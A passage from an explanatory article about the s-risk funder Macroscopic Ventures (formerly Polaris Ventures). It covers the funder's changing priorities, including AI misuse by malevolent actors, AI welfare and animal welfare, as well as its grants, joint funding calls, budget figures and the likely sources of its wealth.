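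The crisis was short. *Financial history: Center on Long-Term Risk*, from the Charity Commission for England and Wales, puts CLR's income at £3.04 million in 2023 and its spending at £2.01 million. CLR spent 17% more than in 2022, despite the cuts to its original plans. The summary does not identify the donors, so it is unclear whether Polaris resumed giving at the old level or CLR found the large institutional funder it was looking for. By 2024 CLR's income had fallen to £2.31 million, slightly less than it spent.

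## From Polaris Ventures to Macroscopic Ventures: priorities and giving, 2024–2026

The funder took its present name between late April 2024 and May 2025. Moneyhouse still listed it as Polaris Ventures at the start of that period, and by early June 2025 it was advertising a job as Macroscopic Ventures. It does not seem to have explained the change publicly, but it may have wanted to avoid confusion with Polaris Partners, the American venture capital firm.

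The association also amended its registered purpose. The German text that OnlineInfo.ch printed in June 2026 has a sentence that was not in the April 2024 version, saying that the association may also work to protect animals and reduce their suffering. The next sentence now refers to the association's "purposes" instead of its "purpose", and the rest of the text is unchanged. Helping animals therefore seems to be an optional second goal alongside improving the lives of future generations, so the funder need not argue that an animal grant will benefit anyone in the future. The printout gives no date for the amendment, but the funder was listing animal welfare among its priorities by April 2026.

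### How the stated priorities changed

The table compares four descriptions of the funder's work. Two are from the EA Forum's wiki, and one is from Macroscopic's advertisement for an operations manager in finance and compliance, which was online by early April 2026. The last is from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders compiled by Manifund, a platform where people publicly propose and fund projects.

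| Date | Priorities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AI, decision theory, game theory, cause prioritisation, population ethics, peace and conflict studies | EA Forum |
| April 2026 | Conflict (for example through cooperative AI), catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, AI welfare | EA Forum |
| April 2026 | AI governance, policy, welfare and cooperation; fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors; animal welfare | Macroscopic |
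| November 2026 | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems; reason and democracy; animal welfare | Manifund |

The oldest description lists academic fields, while the later ones list problems. The public descriptions no longer mention decision theory or population ethics, although both remain in the registered purpose. Cause prioritisation has become something the funder does for itself, and its Idealist profile mentions research into what its own priorities should be. All the descriptions include conflict. The wiki's earlier text did not mention malevolent actors or AI welfare, although neither was new to the funder's circle, since CLR had been working on malevolence since 2020.

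The two descriptions from April 2026 differ on malevolent people and animals. The wiki treats malevolent people as a danger because they might misuse AI. The funder puts them in a separate category of "societal long-term risks", which allows for grants unrelated to AI. The wiki also omits animals, though an editor updated it two weeks after the job post was online. The wiki cites the funder's 2025 "Focus areas" page, so the editor may have relied on an older list. If so, animal welfare became a public priority in late 2025 or early 2026.

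The best evidence of the funder's moral outlook is an earlier job advertisement, Macroscopic Ventures' *Operations Manager*, from the first half of 2025. It required applicants to share the organisation's values, "suffering-focused ethics and longtermism". Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering, compared with creating happiness or other good things. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Someone who holds both views will naturally worry about s-risks, so the advertisement supports the claim that Macroscopic is an s-risk funder much better than its registered purpose does. It is also the funder's own statement, whereas most of the earlier evidence came from its ties to CLR.

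Suffering-focused ethics may also explain the otherwise odd combination of animals and AI systems. If what matters is whether a being can suffer, its species and the material it is made of matter only as evidence of that capacity. Macroscopic's short 2026 advertisement for a compliance job mentions neither value. Macroscopic wrote that it wanted "character and judgment first, skills second", but one job post is weak evidence that the values have changed.

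### The argument about malevolent actors

Althaus and Baumann argued in their 2020 forum post that malevolent dictators had been involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. Malevolent people are rare, but they may be more common among the very powerful, because they often want power badly and have few scruples about how they get it.

Advanced technology could make dictators more dangerous. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and no dictator lives forever. AI systems that did the work of an army and a civil service would remove the first limit. They might also weaken the second, if a ruler could build systems that kept enforcing the same policies after the ruler's death.

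This concern matters especially to people who focus on suffering. Most people who gained control over the future would not want to fill it with suffering, even if they governed badly, but a sadistic or vengeful ruler might. Such a ruler might also be more willing to make cruel threats and carry them out, which connects the problem to the funder's earlier work on bargaining between AI systems.

Althaus and Baumann suggested developing hard-to-cheat tests for malevolent traits and using them to screen candidates for very powerful positions. This is difficult because the traits are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of both the dangerous and the harmless candidates. It will catch 9 of the 10 dangerous candidates but also flag 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so only one in twelve of the people it flags will be dangerous. Rivals could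 also exploit a flawed test to discredit each other, and a ruler who had already taken power could refuse to take it.

Some historians and political scientists would object to an earlier step in the argument. Personality alone does not make someone a dictator. Stalin needed a party that already accepted violence, and many of the people who carried out his orders were probably not sadists. It is also hard to diagnose a dead politician's personality from records of what he did, since anyone who orders mass murder will look psychopathic in hindsight. On this view, a funder should support courts and elections that would restrain leaders whatever their character.

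The funder's current wording partly meets this objection because it covers fanatical ideologies as well as malevolent individuals. A fanatic may be kind and self-sacrificing, and a test for psychopathy would not identify them as a psychopath, yet they may be certain enough of a cause to accept enormous harm to people outside it. Ideologies can also last much longer than leaders. But fanaticism is a much vaguer target. People disagree about which ideologies are fanatical, and a funder that tries to reduce them could easily end up taking sides in ordinary politics. Manifund lists "reason and democracy" as one of Macroscopic's areas, which describes the same kind of work more neutrally.

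The EA Forum entry lists compute governance and information security as the main approaches to misuse of AI. Compute governance means controlling or monitoring the large quantities of chips needed to build and run advanced AI. Information security includes preventing thieves from copying a finished model. Both avoid the problem of diagnosis because they make it harder for anyone to misuse AI without permission.

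Tight security and chip controls do less against someone who already has access to advanced AI. If a malevolent person runs a leading AI company, or the government that regulates it, tight security protects their advantage. Stricter chip controls could make matters worse by leaving advanced AI in fewer hands. Whether these measures reduce the risk depends on whether outsiders who steal or buy access are more likely to misuse AI than insiders who already have it.

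In autumn 2026 the funder also supported work on the second problem. It collaborated with the Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit that funds AI safety, on a call for proposals about "middle powers", meaning countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada that are influential but unlikely to build the most advanced AI first. Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, drafted by Julian Hazell and Oscar Delaney, warned that a company, state or small group that controlled the most advanced AI could hold power that nobody else could check. It argued that AI is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democratic countries shapes it.

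### Why fund AI welfare under uncertainty

Nobody knows whether any AI system can suffer. The usual argument for funding research on the question anyway is based on expected value. If there is a 1% chance that a certain kind of system can suffer, and companies run 100 million copies of it, the expected number of suffering systems is one million. In this example, there is a 99% chance that none of them suffers and the research does nothing for them, but the possible harm is so large that a modest amount of research could still be a good use of money.

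A donor might reasonably wait until scientists know more, particularly since more capable AI systems could help with the research. The case for acting early is that companies are already deciding how to build and treat these systems. If the systems later turn out to be able to suffer, whole industries may depend on practices that would then be expensive to change. Farm animal advocates face this problem now. An s-risk funder has a further reason to care, because digital minds would be easy to copy, and the great majority of beings in a very large future civilisation might be digital.

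Sceptics doubt the 1%. Some think that feelings depend on a living body, with needs and a metabolism, and that no computer program will have them however well it talks. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a model will produce convincing descriptions of pain whether or not it feels any. Without a good test, the probability is a guess, and an estimate made by multiplying it by 100 million is no more reliable. The same method could justify spending on almost any strange possibility if the numbers were large enough.

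There are practical objections too. Even if a system could suffer, researchers might not be able to tell what was good or bad for it, and a well-meant policy could make things worse. Legal protection for AI systems could also make it harder to shut down a dangerous one. A donor who cares about suffering can already help animals, for which the evidence of suffering is much stronger.

These objections are more convincing against expensive protections than against research. Research that found AI systems can't suffer would still be useful, because donors and companies could stop worrying about it. Macroscopic's known grants in this area are mostly for research and for building up the field. It also funds animal welfare, so not all of its giving depends on whether AI systems can suffer.

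### Grants and joint calls since 2024

New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy programme studies the minds of animals and AI systems and what people might owe them. On 31 May 2024, Sofia Fogel announced a $6 million endowment for it. The EA Forum entry lists the programme among Macroscopic's past grants but does not give Macroscopic's share of the endowment. Endowments usually pay out only a small part of their value each year. At 4%, this one would provide $240,000 a year, which could pay for two or three researchers.

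In 2025 Macroscopic took part in the Digital Sentience Consortium with Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, and The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The consortium offered fellowships for research on whether AI systems could be sentient, fellowships for people moving into the field from other careers, and grants for applied work on how society should respond. The career-change fellowships are a sign of how small the field was, since funders rarely need to pay for such moves when they already have plenty of applicants.

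The field also depends on few donors. Longview has a private fund for work on digital minds, but according to Manifund, the fund had no live web page in November 2026. If one of these funders stops giving, researchers may find it hard to replace the money.

The EA Forum entry lists the Institute for Law and AI, CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation among the funder's other grantees. Granted AI, a search site for grant applicants, adds Eleos AI, which works on AI welfare; Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with a long record of work on animals; and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The site does not cite sources for these grants or give their sizes, so its list is less reliable than a statement by the funder or a grantee.

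For the call about middle powers, Astralis Foundation expected to award around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applicants could, for example, propose ways for middle powers to gain influence over AI through their role in the chip supply chain, or to act as neutral parties who check that the United States and China are keeping an agreement. The six advisers include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The deadline was 23 October 2026, and the organisers promised final decisions within eight weeks. The announcement does not specify Macroscopic's share of the $10 million.

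An open call is unusual for this funder. According to Manifund, people can email it a proposal, but it does not reply to most of those it receives and finds most of its grantees through its own research. This saves a small team a lot of reading, but it gives an unknown researcher with a good idea little chance of reaching the funder, a weakness CLR admitted in its own recommendations in 2021. The joint call lets Macroscopic hear from researchers it does not know while Astralis runs the process.

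### How much the funder gives

The figures for each year are easy to misread because they measure different things.

| Year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $10 million | Grants | Granted AI |
| 2025 | $30 million | Budget for grants and investments together | Macroscopic Ventures |
| 2025 | About $30 million | Grants | EA Forum |
| 2026 | Up to $100 million | Capacity for grants and investments together | Macroscopic |

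No second source confirms the 2024 figure. It is plausible as a step towards the larger 2025 budget, but a site that compiles grant listings could easily have copied an outdated number.

The two figures for 2025 may not confirm each other. The funder had allocated $30 million to grants and investments combined, but according to the wiki entry, it gave about $30 million in grants alone. Both could be true if the funder spent more than it had planned or made hardly any investments. Alternatively, a wiki editor may have described the combined budget as grants. Manifund also gives the $30 million figure, but its footnote cites the wiki entry, so it is not independent evidence.

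The $100 million for 2026 is a maximum, and no source yet gives the amount Macroscopic has spent this year. In the funder's job post, the maximum covers both grants and investments. But Manifund quotes the funder's grants page as describing a plan to "give up to $100m in total" to organisations and individuals, which could leave little or no room for investments within the same limit.

Even by the lower figures, Macroscopic is a large funder in its field. Manifund's table for 2025 ranks it fourth among funders of AI safety, after Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) at $409 million, Longview at $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million. The table probably overstates Macroscopic's funding slightly, because it is meant to cover only AI safety but uses Macroscopic's full $100 million for 2026, some of which will go to animals and to work on democracy.

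The staff has grown more slowly than the budget. Macroscopic had a team of 14 in April 2026, and by November its website listed 17 people. Manifund estimates that 11 of them work on AI safety. One grants director covered AI governance, the only named AI programme, and one of the three grants associates worked on animal welfare. If Macroscopic gave away $100 million in a year in grants averaging $1 million, this team would have to choose and monitor 100 grants. Its grants range from $100,000 to $15 million, and giving larger ones would reduce the team's workload but make each mistake more expensive.

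### Where the money comes from

The funder has not explained how it can afford to grow this fast. In February 2023 it reported assets of $150 million, including $30 million frozen at FTX. If it gave $10 million in 2024 and $30 million in 2025, and spent the full $100 million in 2026, the total would be $140 million, nearly everything it had. Its assets would fall by somewhat less than that, because money it invests remains an asset. Still, Macroscopic wrote in 2026 that it expected to deploy "significantly more capital in the years ahead". It would be unlikely to expect that if it were about to run out of money, so its wealth has most likely grown a good deal since 2023.

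Its shares in Anthropic are the most likely reason. In September 2025 Anthropic announced a funding round that valued the company at $183 billion. At that valuation, a 0.1% stake would have been worth $183 million, more than all of the funder's reported assets in early 2023. But it is not public how large the funder's stake is or whether it has sold any shares.

The frozen FTX account may have helped too. Under FTX's bankruptcy plan, which took effect in January 2025, most customers were to receive at least the full dollar value their accounts had when the exchange failed. If the funder kept its claim instead of selling it at a discount, the payments could have covered roughly a year's budget at the 2025 level. New donors are a less likely explanation because, according to Manifund, Macroscopic is not seeking donations. It does advise people who want to give more than $1 million to causes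 it supports.

Macroscopic still invests in companies, and in 2025 its new operations manager was to help process private investments. The wiki entry lists only the two rounds of Anthropic shares, so it is hard to judge how much the funder now invests or whether its later investments relate to AI safety. In its 2026 job post, Macroscopic described the legal questions around its AI-related investments as novel.

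Other funders have dealt with the resulting conflict of interest more openly. Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that by default it would keep no stake in the AI companies it invests in. According to Manifund, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy grants might affect. Macroscopic has not announced a similar rule, although it now funds AI policy on a larger scale than in 2021. Its partner Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, but that policy, like GovAI's, does not appear to cover money from a nonprofit that holds shares in such a company.
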